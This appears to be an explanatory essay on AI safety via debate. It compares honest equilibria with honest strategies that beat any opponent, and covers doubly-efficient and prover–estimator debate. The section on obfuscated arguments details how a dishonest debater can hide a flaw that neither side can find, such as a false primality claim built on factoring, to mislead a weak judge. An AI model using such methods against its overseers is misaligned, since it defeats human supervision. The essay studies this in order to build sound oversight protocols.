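# Honest debaters that beat any opponent, compared with honest equilibria, in AI debate

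## The debate game and what it can mean for honesty to win

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check on their own. Two models argue over an answer, a judge who knows far less than either model picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hypothesised that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a judge who would never find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the other debater points it out.

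The running example is a person choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only this narrow point, without surveying every destination or every argument for and against each.

Theorists have since proved many results about when honest debaters win such games, but "honesty wins" can mean two different things. Some theorems show only that honest play occurs at an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater has a reason to change strategy. Others give a specific honest strategy that is computationally feasible and beats every opponent. How much stronger an unbeatable honest strategy is than an honest equilibrium depends on details that a very small game can illustrate.

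### The players, the judge and the oracle

The theory strips debate down to a question with a yes-or-no answer. Alice proposes an answer and defends it, and Bob challenges it. The debate protocol is the rulebook: it fixes which messages the two exchange and how the judge's verdict turns into payoffs. The payoffs sum to zero, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. (In the 2018 proposal both debaters state an answer of their own. Several later protocols give Alice and Bob quite different jobs.)

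The judge is a fast, simple procedure that can consult human judgment. Papers in this area model that judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that in training, a human rater answers the judge's questions to the oracle, while a debater that consults the oracle is predicting what a human would answer, based on its pretraining or earlier debates. The number of questions the judge asks therefore determines how much human work the protocol needs, and theorists try to keep that number constant however long the argument grows.

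The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known how a weak verifier can check the claims of a single, much more powerful prover, but their main theorems fail when the computation depends on a black box. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again, which is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to prove in 2023.

### Completeness and soundness

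Completeness and soundness, two of the central terms, come from the study of interactive proofs in complexity theory, where an untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definitions. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is "yes" when that is true, and sound if no prover can convince it of a "yes" that is false.

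Debate keeps the terms completeness and soundness but adds an opponent, Bob. Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice with a correct claim wins, or earns a stated payoff, whatever Bob does. Soundness guarantees that an Alice with a false claim loses. Soundness depends on Bob to expose the falsehood, since a judge who could do so alone would not need a debate.

The 2023 definition quantifies this with an honest Alice, an honest Bob and two thresholds, $c > \tfrac12 > s$. If the true answer is yes, the judge accepts the honest Alice's claim with probability at least $c$ against every possible Bob. If the true answer is no, the honest Bob holds the probability of acceptance to at most $s$ against every possible Alice. The dishonest debater has unlimited computation. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between $c$ and $s$.

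In that definition, the same honest Bob must face every Alice. Other theorems prove a weaker result, in which Bob's strategy can depend on which Alice he faces.

### A game with three steps

Suppose the right answer is no and Alice claims yes. Exactly one of the three steps in her argument is false, and she chooses which one. Bob may name one step, and the judge asks the oracle whether that step is true. Bob wins if it is false, and Alice wins if it is true.

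Bob sees all three steps but cannot work out on his own which one fails. This setup is less artificial than it looks. Irving and colleagues note that when models have limited capacity, a game in which all information is visible can behave like a game of hidden information. Bob can read a step but not evaluate it, which puts him in much the same position as a card player who cannot see the other player's hand.

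A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as "hide the flaw in step 1" or "check step 1". A mixed strategy is a random choice with stated probabilities. Bob's chance of winning looks like this:

| Bob's strategy | Flaw in step 1 | Flaw in step 2 | Flaw in step 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check a step at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

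Every column for a hiding place contains a 1, so for every fixed hiding place there is a Bob who always wins. But no single Bob always wins against every Alice. Suppose Bob checks the three steps with probabilities $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. He wins against a flaw in step $i$ with probability $b_i$. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3, and an Alice who puts the flaw in that step limits Bob's chance of winning to that probability. A Bob who checks each step with probability 1/3 guarantees himself a 1/3 chance of winning, and no Bob can guarantee more.

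"For every Alice there is a Bob" allows a different Bob for each Alice, while "there is a Bob for every Alice" means here that a single Bob works against all of them. The difference matters in practice because a proof of the first, weaker statement may construct Bob from Alice, for instance by running copies of her, in which case a new Alice requires a new Bob.

The game resembles older search games. In the one studied in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023), a hider picks one of $n$ boxes and a searcher opens them in turn. The payoff there is the length of the search, but the hider again does best to use each box with probability $1/n$ when the boxes are identical. Likewise, if an argument has $n$ steps and one hidden flaw, Bob has a guaranteed chance of only $1/n$ of finding it. This is a serious problem for long arguments, and later protocols are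 designed mainly to address it.

A 1/3 chance of exposing a lie is not bad in itself, because the debaters can repeat the game, with Alice losing the whole match if any round exposes a false step. An honest Alice, with a true claim and three true steps, never loses. If Bob chooses uniformly at random, a lying Alice survives $k$ rounds with probability $(2/3)^k$, which falls below one percent at twelve rounds.

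### Four ways for a strategy to be good

A security strategy guarantees its player a stated payoff against every opponent. Checking a step at random is a security strategy for Bob that guarantees him 1/3. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) calls the strategy with the highest such guarantee a maxmin strategy.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent strategy. This is a much stricter requirement than equilibrium, and a Bob who chooses evenly at random doesn't meet it. Against an Alice who always uses step 1 as her hiding place, he wins a third of the time, while a Bob who checks step 1 wins every time. Bob has no dominant strategy here because each hiding place has a different best reply.

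A strategy that is certain to win against every opponent is dominant as well as secure, because no alternative can improve on it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes honesty in its protocol as a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the description should be read in this sense. Honest Alice wins with certainty, and honest Bob wins with probability close to 1 once the protocol has run enough times. In a single run, Bob has only a security strategy with a modest guarantee, like Bob in the toy game.

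A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If Alice chooses where to hide the flaw uniformly at random and Bob chooses where to check the same way, Bob wins a third of the time, and neither player can change that alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because Alice would do better to move the flaw if Bob's check finds it, and Bob would do better to check elsewhere if it doesn't.

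In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other plays a best response to it. The result depends on what the leader reveals. If Alice had to announce the step itself, Bob would always win. *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security* (Conitzer, 2012) describes the standard, weaker assumption that the opponent can predict the leader's probabilities but not which action will be drawn. If Alice announces "each step with probability 1/3", Bob gains no advantage and again wins a third of the time.

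In zero-sum games, going first can only be a disadvantage, since the second player can adapt. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain that this disadvantage disappears when both players use optimal mixed strategies. Stackelberg and Nash strategies therefore coincide in two-player zero-sum games, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states explicitly. They can differ in other games. In one small game that Conitzer analyzes, where the players' interests partly overlap, being able to commit to a strategy raises the leader's payoff from 1 to as much as 2.5.

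### What an equilibrium strategy already secures

If honest play is an equilibrium strategy in a finite zero-sum game, its expected score against any opponent is at least as high as its score in equilibrium. In other kinds of games, this guarantee can fail when the opponent departs from the equilibrium. Discussions of debate often miss that the guarantee holds against every opponent in the zero-sum case.

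The proof is short, and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Zero Sum Games* (2005) give a version of it. In a Nash equilibrium, Alice cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Because lowering Bob's payoff would raise hers, she cannot push him below his equilibrium payoff $v$ while he keeps to his equilibrium strategy. By the same reasoning, Alice's equilibrium strategy holds Bob to at most $v$ whatever he plays, so none of his strategies can guarantee him more. Bob's equilibrium strategy is therefore a security strategy with the best guarantee available, and $v$ is the value of the game. Baez's *Game Theory (Part 17)* goes through the argument with mixed strategies line by line.

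Rubinstein adds that, as a consequence, all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, and that Alice's strategy from one equilibrium and Bob's from another together form an equilibrium.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 expresses the same fact as an equation. With $u(a,b)$ for Bob's payoff, and $a$ and $b$ ranging over mixed strategies,

$$\max_b \min_a u(a,b) \;=\; \min_a \max_b u(a,b) \;=\; v.$$

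On the left side, Bob commits to one strategy and faces the Alice who does best against it, while on the right side, Alice commits first and Bob adapts. These are the same two orders of "every Alice" and "some Bob" as before. If the players can only make fixed choices, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 in the toy game, which is the widest possible gap. If both players can randomise, both sides equal 1/3. So a theorem that gives a good Bob for each Alice also gives a single Bob who is good against every Alice, as long as "each Alice" includes those who randomise and Bob can randomise too. Both conditions are needed. For example, someone who considered only fixed hiding places would wrongly conclude that Bob can always win.

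The theorem applies to debate as theorists now set it up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate as a zero-sum game in which each side picks from a finite set of strategies, such as all language models of a given architecture and size.

This requires the players' payoffs to be opposed. In the prover–verifier games of Anil and colleagues, training rewards the verifier for a correct answer and the prover for a "yes", so their payoffs sometimes align. A verifier that ignores the prover can then be part of a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can make the messages useful by changing only its own strategy. The order of commitment also matters greatly. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier commits before it sees the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete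 and sound protocols.

Even in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the whole game, which can be very little. So far Alice has had to lie. Suppose she can now also answer truthfully, with three true steps that survive any check. An honest Alice always wins, so the value of the game to Bob is a zero chance of winning. Alice is always honest in equilibrium, because any lie, even one she tells rarely, loses to some check. But every strategy for Bob is now an equilibrium strategy, including always checking step 1, which loses every time to a liar whose false step is step 2. Soundness concerns how well Bob does after Alice has made a false claim, and playing an equilibrium strategy of the larger game does not ensure that he does well then.

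### Five tests for a guarantee

An equilibrium strategy already holds up against every opponent in the game, so an honest equilibrium differs from an unbeatable honest debater in other ways. Five questions show these differences, and a theorem can be strong on one and weak on another.

1. Does the guarantee cover opponents outside the bounded strategy set? Suppose models of a certain size can disguise a flaw in step 1 or step 2, but not in step 3. The equilibrium Bob then divides his checks between steps 1 and 2 and wins half the time. A more capable Alice who can disguise a flaw in step 3 beats him in every debate, although the evenly random Bob would still catch her in a third of them. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, allows the dishonest side unlimited computation. The soundness guarantee of prover–estimator debate covers only Alices from a fixed set.

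2. Is the honest strategy efficient? A Bob who evaluated all three steps for himself would always win, but each evaluation might take longer than any computer could run. Theorists measure cost in more than one way. The 2023 definition requires honest debaters to run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The soundness theorem for prover–estimator debate measures Bob against Alice instead, and asks only that he need not much more computation than she does.

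3. Can anyone write the strategy down, or does the proof show only that it exists? "Check a step at random" is a complete recipe. The minimax theorem offers no such thing, and in a game with exponentially many strategies the optimal mixture may be too large to store. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, soften this considerably. They prove that a player can come within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the payoff range by choosing evenly from a list of about $\ln(N)/2\epsilon^2$ pure strategies, where $N$ is the number of pure strategies open to the opponent. For an opponent with $2^{1000}$ strategies and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the list has about 35,000 entries. But the proof draws the list at random from the optimal mixture, so it establishes that a good list exists without producing one.

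4. Does the guarantee hold for each question, or on average over many? The 2026 definition of a debate game draws the question from a distribution and averages the payoffs. Imagine a hundred equally likely questions on which Alice lies, with a Bob who checks at random on ninety-nine and always overlooks the flaw on the last. His overall chance of winning slips from 0.333 to 0.330, a change that an average guarantee with a little slack would never register, and on that last question Alice can lie with impunity. Li and colleagues count the move from average-case to worst-case correctness among the main gains of their protocol.

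5. Is every equilibrium honest, or only some? All equilibria of a zero-sum game pay the same, but they need not contain the same answers. Go back to the version in which Alice may tell the truth, and suppose the oracle wrongly approves whatever she writes in step 3. Honest play is still an equilibrium. So is lying in step 3 every time, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. Irving and colleagues hoped for honesty in all Nash equilibria, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in 2026, likewise count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. Approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain a little by deviating, leave some room for lies even when the oracle is reliable. If the tolerated gain is $\alpha$ in the chance of winning, Alice can lie in a fraction $3\alpha$ of debates by spreading the flaws evenly over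 the three steps, because any Bob then exposes her in only $\alpha$ of them.

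## The case that an honest equilibrium is enough, and the obfuscated-arguments objection

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on equilibrium. They hoped that every Nash equilibrium would be honest and that models trained by debating copies of themselves would end up close to one.

The game of Go makes this plausible. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, makes moves that no amateur can evaluate. But an amateur can have two copies of the program play out the game from a given move, then count the score at the end. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, which is far too large to inspect, but a single game between two strong players follows one path through the tree and is good evidence about the opening. In a debate, the tree contains every point and counterpoint that bears on the question, and the judge also sees one path.

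### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues made the analogy exact by replacing the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. If $H$ has to answer questions alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If one debater may hand it a solution $x$ to check, the class grows to NP. If Bob may then reply with some $y$, Alice wins with best play exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

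that is, when she has a statement $x$ that survives every reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the question's length. The computer can overwrite its memory, so the computation may run for exponentially many steps. One PSPACE problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. The proof is one line long because a textbook result puts every PSPACE problem in the form of alternating "there is" and "for all", and one debater plays the "there is" part while the other plays the "for all" part.

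The idea is older than AI debate. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied alternating Turing machines, abstract computers in which two sides take turns making choices, one aiming for the answer yes and the other for no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this is the same as asking what a polynomial-time judge can learn from two unlimited debaters. In 1997, Feige and Kilian had two unlimited provers compete before a polynomial-time verifier and settled PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than ordinary interactive proofs need.

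### Halving a claim until one step is left

Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a long computation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half whose count is wrong, and Alice must split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | True number | Her claims for the two halves |
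|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob now points at 15, and the judge finds that it is not prime. Over the whole debate the judge has done four additions and tested one number. For a range up to $2^n$ the debate takes $n$ rounds, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

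The same method works for any deterministic computation. Alice states the result after $T$ steps and the state of the computation after $T/2$ steps, Bob says which half contains an error, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on until they disagree about a single step. This takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, or thirty for a billion steps. The state has to be short enough for the judge to read, which is why memory is limited. The computation also can't involve chance, because a dishonest Alice could choose random outcomes that make every step look plausible but the final result very improbable.

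If a claim about a stretch of computation is false, at least one of its halves is false, so Bob can keep naming a false half until he reaches a false step that the judge can check. If the claim is true, an honest Alice never says anything false for him to find. So when the debaters have unlimited computing power, honest Alice and honest Bob each have a strategy that beats every opponent, which is a stronger result than honesty being an equilibrium.

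### Why equilibrium looked sufficient

The theorem implies that debate could supervise answers to questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. An equilibrium strategy in this zero-sum game also guarantees at least the equilibrium expected payoff against any opponent in the game. Self-play can search for such a strategy, so nobody has to write it by hand. By 2018, self-play had produced superhuman or very strong programs for Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. It also adjusts the difficulty of training automatically, because a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and each side's task gets harder as the other improves.

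Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. In those debates the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the debate, the right digit won 74.4% of the time.

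That is decent evidence that good play can favour honesty, but the game is very easy to play well. The debaters searched through 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge's network during the search. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the honest side's best move is too hard to compute.

The theorem doesn't settle this either. Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters "arbitrary computational power" and called their complexity results analogies. The halving protocol relies on this assumption only when Bob names the false half. To do that in the prime-counting debate, he has to know the true counts, and for large ranges he would have to be able to do the computation that the debate is meant to spare the judge.

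### What happened when people debated

Researchers at OpenAI tested debate using people in place of models during the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two people who knew some physics, with a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other had to defend a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One example is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

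Free-form debates fell short of this, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded with a version of the recursive protocol, in which each side makes a few short claims, the other side objects, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim.

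Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, depending on which part of the argument was being challenged. To stop this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds. In debates between people, a teammate could stand in for the copy. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

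One problem remained after every change to the rules. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that the pressures differed, so the distances did too. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

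Barnes and Christiano named the problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. They reported that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They credited Irving and others with seeing years earlier that optimal play might be intractable. Their new claim was that people arguing in ordinary language can create this situation on purpose, and that it is hard to distinguish from honest play.

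This evidence is suggestive rather than firm. Barnes and Christiano published example arguments but did not report how often these fooled judges, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could spot the flaws. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had looked over a number of such arguments and found them convincing, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

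### How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* describes how Alice can defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as not, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false: the implication if $A$ is true, and $A$ itself otherwise. When Bob challenges either one, Alice splits it in a similar way, using a new statement $B$ that is also as likely to be true as not. After $d$ rounds the full argument has $2^d$ end points, and exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. At twenty rounds, Bob has about one chance in a million of reaching the flaw.

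This takes Alice little work, because she writes out only the branch that Bob chooses. Bob is also worse off than in the three-step game, where Alice knew where she had put the flaw. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make lies trivial to discover. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, reading her activations would confirm that she is lying, which Bob already knows, but it would not tell him where the flaw is, because she doesn't know either.

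The standard mathematical example uses factoring. Let $N$ be the product of two primes, each about 300 digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $N$ is composite, without revealing a factor. Alice nevertheless claims that $N$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into $q$ intervals and claims that none contains a factor of $N$. Since $N$ has only two factors in that range, at most two of her $q$ claims are false. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into $q$ smaller ones, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides $N$.

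Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that a factor exists, but neither knows where it is. Bob knows roughly how long the factors are, which helps him at first, but Alice can compensate by placing the boundaries so that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side. If Bob chooses an interval without a factor even once, everything Alice claims from then on is true and she wins.

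If Bob reliably chose correctly, he would finish every debate with a factor of $N$, so any efficient winning strategy for him would also be an efficient way to factor numbers. Nobody knows a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on there being none. Bob could still win by having every interval checked, but the debate would then be no more efficient than an exhaustive search, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out.

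Barnes and Christiano did not think that this particular example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater can present the primality test with a proof that it works, and a judge may well see that a mistake in a short proof is easier to find than a factor of $N$. The dishonest debater can still reply that the proof has a flaw that nobody can locate. The two sides then look alike to the judge, because every step that anyone checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step checked in the dishonest one.

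In physics, honest arguments were harder to tell apart from obfuscated ones because they were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around thirty statements with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident at the end points to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably asking too much.

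### What breaks

If both players have unlimited computing power, Bob factors $N$ and names the right interval every time. Alice therefore always loses if she lies and always wins if she is honest.

If both players are limited to computations that a real machine can finish, Bob can no longer use his winning strategy, and Alice's lie succeeds unless he guesses correctly at every round. Honesty improves her odds only by that tiny chance, so even a very small handicap to honest play outweighs it. For example, if the judge misunderstands one primality proof in a hundred but never makes a mistake in division, an honest Alice wins 99% of her debates about $N$ while a lying Alice wins almost all of them, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

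A more suspicious judge does not help. If the judge rejects any long argument in which Bob alleges a flaw he cannot locate, Bob can defeat every correct long argument by making the same allegation.

Game theorists had encountered this difficulty before. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) analyses a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he can factor it. In standard game theory, Bob always has a winning strategy, but in practice we would expect Alice to win. If computing time reduces the players' payoffs, Bob always wins when factoring is easy on average, and otherwise there are equilibria in which Alice gets a large payoff. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) adds that players with limited computation may have no best response at all, especially in cryptographic problems. Fixing a finite set of models for each side, as in the 2026 definition of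 a debate game, guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is honest.

The five tests locate the damage:

| Test | Unlimited debaters | Debaters with realistic computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Covers opponents outside a bounded set | Yes, every possible opponent | No, an Alice no more capable than Bob can beat him |
| Honest strategy is efficient | No, it may take exponential time | No, winning can require factoring |
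| Someone can write the strategy down | Yes: "name a false half" | Yes, but Bob cannot carry it out |
| Holds for each question | Yes | No, it fails wherever Alice can obfuscate |
| Every equilibrium is honest | Yes, with a reliable judge | No, lies can pay as well as the truth or better |

The last "yes" for unlimited debaters holds because Alice always wins by telling the truth, and any lie she tells loses to an honest Bob. The 2018 result is therefore very strong on everything except efficiency, but without efficiency it loses most of its other strengths.

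People who defend debate by appealing to its equilibria now accept this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training reaching an approximate equilibrium. It identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, and calls for a proof that the chosen protocol avoids them.

### Which arguments remain safe

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's compact internal concepts would let it find its way through arguments far too long to write out, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust essentially only the conclusions in a class called MA, where someone can write out the entire proof and a fast randomised checker can verify it. For problems in that class, the debaters could write out the whole proof instead of using recursion.

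A judge can trust an argument when Bob could find a flaw in it by searching at random. Bob can do this if the argument is short enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Doubly-efficient debate takes the first approach by having Alice write out her whole argument, while prover–estimator debate and the 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues rely on robustness. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

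## Doubly-efficient debate: an efficient honest debater against an unlimited opponent

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater win by doing computations that no real model could finish. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited only the honest debater, which must win in polynomial time against an opponent with unlimited computation. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient, as they explain in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their protocols achieve this by making Alice write out her argument in full, so that any flaw is in text Bob can inspect.

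### The definition and where it comes from

The model starts with a procedure $M$ that would answer a question $x$ if someone followed it faithfully. $M$ can be computer code or instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps query the human-judgment oracle. Alice claims that $M$ outputs yes on $x$, and Bob disputes this.

Definition 4.1 of the 2023 paper gives each protocol three budgets. The honest Alice $A$ and the honest Bob $B$ each run in time $P_{\text{time}}$, the judge $V$ runs in time $V_{\text{time}}$, and the judge asks the oracle $q$ questions. Let $L$ be the set of questions whose true answer is yes. Completeness and soundness, with thresholds $c > \tfrac12 > s$, then read

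$$x\in L:\ \ \Pr[V \text{ accepts in } (A,B')]\ge c \ \text{ for every } B',$$
$$x\notin L:\ \ \Pr[V \text{ accepts in } (A',B)]\le s \ \text{ for every } A'.$$

The primes mark the unlimited opponents. In a doubly-efficient protocol, $P_{\text{time}}$ must be polynomial in the length of $x$. The judge's time must be at most linear in the length of $x$ and of a single oracle question, and $q$ should ideally be constant. The definition covers only debates with one honest side, so it gives no guarantee when both sides cheat.

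This combination of a limited honest party and an unlimited dishonest one comes from research on delegating computations. Projects such as SETI@home farm out work to volunteers' computers, and the organisers need to check the results without redoing the work. Earlier interactive proofs did not suit this task because the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy problems. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 conference paper, asked for an honest prover who is a "muggle", an ordinary person without magical powers. Their prover runs in polynomial time, their verifier takes little longer than it needs to read the input, and they assume no limit on a cheating prover's power. The verifier is this fast only for computations that split into many parallel parts. The method also cannot handle steps that consult a black box,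 because it has a single prover.

A second line of work adds a competing prover. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) lets a weak client send the same job to several servers, and the client is sure to learn the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The journal paper *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype called Quin that does this for ordinary Windows programs running on cloud servers. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. This general protocol relies on hash functions, which turn long data into short fingerprints, so a server with enough computing power to forge a fingerprint could cheat. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning by having a learner judge the quality of black-box models by questioning two competing provers, one of them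 honest.

Doubly-efficient debate also relies on one honest competitor. It removes the hash functions, so it can allow opponents with unlimited computing power, and it allows steps that only a person can judge.

### An argument with every step written down

The halving debate, in which Bob repeatedly picks the false half of a computation, already meets the new definition if the computation is short enough for the debaters to run. Suppose $M$ takes $T$ steps and uses memory $S$. An honest Alice runs $M$ once and reads off the midpoint needed in each round. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretches, which halve in length each round, so his total work is a small multiple of $T$.

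Under Theorem 5.1, the honest side always wins. Honest debaters need time $O(T\log T)$, meaning at most a fixed multiple of $T\log T$, while the judge needs time $O(S\log T)$ and asks a fixed number of oracle questions. The judge still has to read about $\log_2 T$ snapshots of the computation's memory, which is a lot if each one contains, say, the text of several hundred studies.

Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory by adding cross-examination, the questioning of separate copies of a debater that Barnes and colleagues had used against ambiguous arguments. In the 2023 definition, the copies cannot communicate, and the judge may read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. With language models, removing the earlier messages from a model's context is enough to produce such a copy. The deterministic protocol needs only the selective reading:

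1. Alice writes a transcript of $M$ running on $x$. It records the result of every step, including her prediction of the oracle's answer to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries that the step uses.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking the oracle at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

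Brown-Cohen and colleagues have contracts in mind as one use, since a misplaced comma in a legal text has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. For example, a procedure might ask whether a lawyer would approve each clause of a 2,000-clause contract. After each clause, it updates a running verdict, which stays at yes until the first rejection. Alice's transcript has 4,000 entries, half of them predicted answers and half running verdicts.

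If a lawyer would reject clause 1,314, the correct final verdict is no. To end on yes, a lying Alice must either write that the lawyer approves clause 1,314 or write a running verdict that doesn't follow from the entries before it. Bob points to that entry, and the judge checks it by either asking a lawyer about one clause or comparing a few entries without consulting anyone.

In general, suppose the true result is no and Alice's transcript ends in yes. Bob runs $M$ himself and points to the first entry where her transcript differs from his. Everything before that entry is correct, so the entry doesn't follow from what precedes it, and the judge finds it wrong. If the true result is yes, an honest Alice copies out the real run of $M$, so any entry Bob points to passes the check. The proof doesn't depend on how Alice produced her transcript or how long she took, so her computing power is irrelevant.

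Honest debaters again need time $O(T\log T)$. The judge needs only $O(l\log T)$ time, where $l$ is the length of an oracle question, and asks at most one such question, however many clauses the contract has.

### How little the judge has to read

Even a judge who checks only one step must read enough to know which step Bob means. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide correctly.

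The judge needs to read only a few bits if the debaters check the judge's own reasoning. In any debate, the judge's procedure can be written as a circuit of $m$ logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of $\log_2 m + 3$ bits.

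It follows that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. The problems that can be decided this way are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which also allows the computation a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each question length. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, because a judge who reads $k$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than $2^k$ positions it could ever read. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

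For a question a million bits long, the paper says the judge reads around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. The guaranteed maximum depends on the judge's original procedure. If that took a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and no human-judgment oracle, and the paper leaves realistic debaters and human judgments as open problems. It therefore shows that the judge can read less in the 2018 kind of debate, but it doesn't make the honest strategy any easier to carry out.

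### When people disagree

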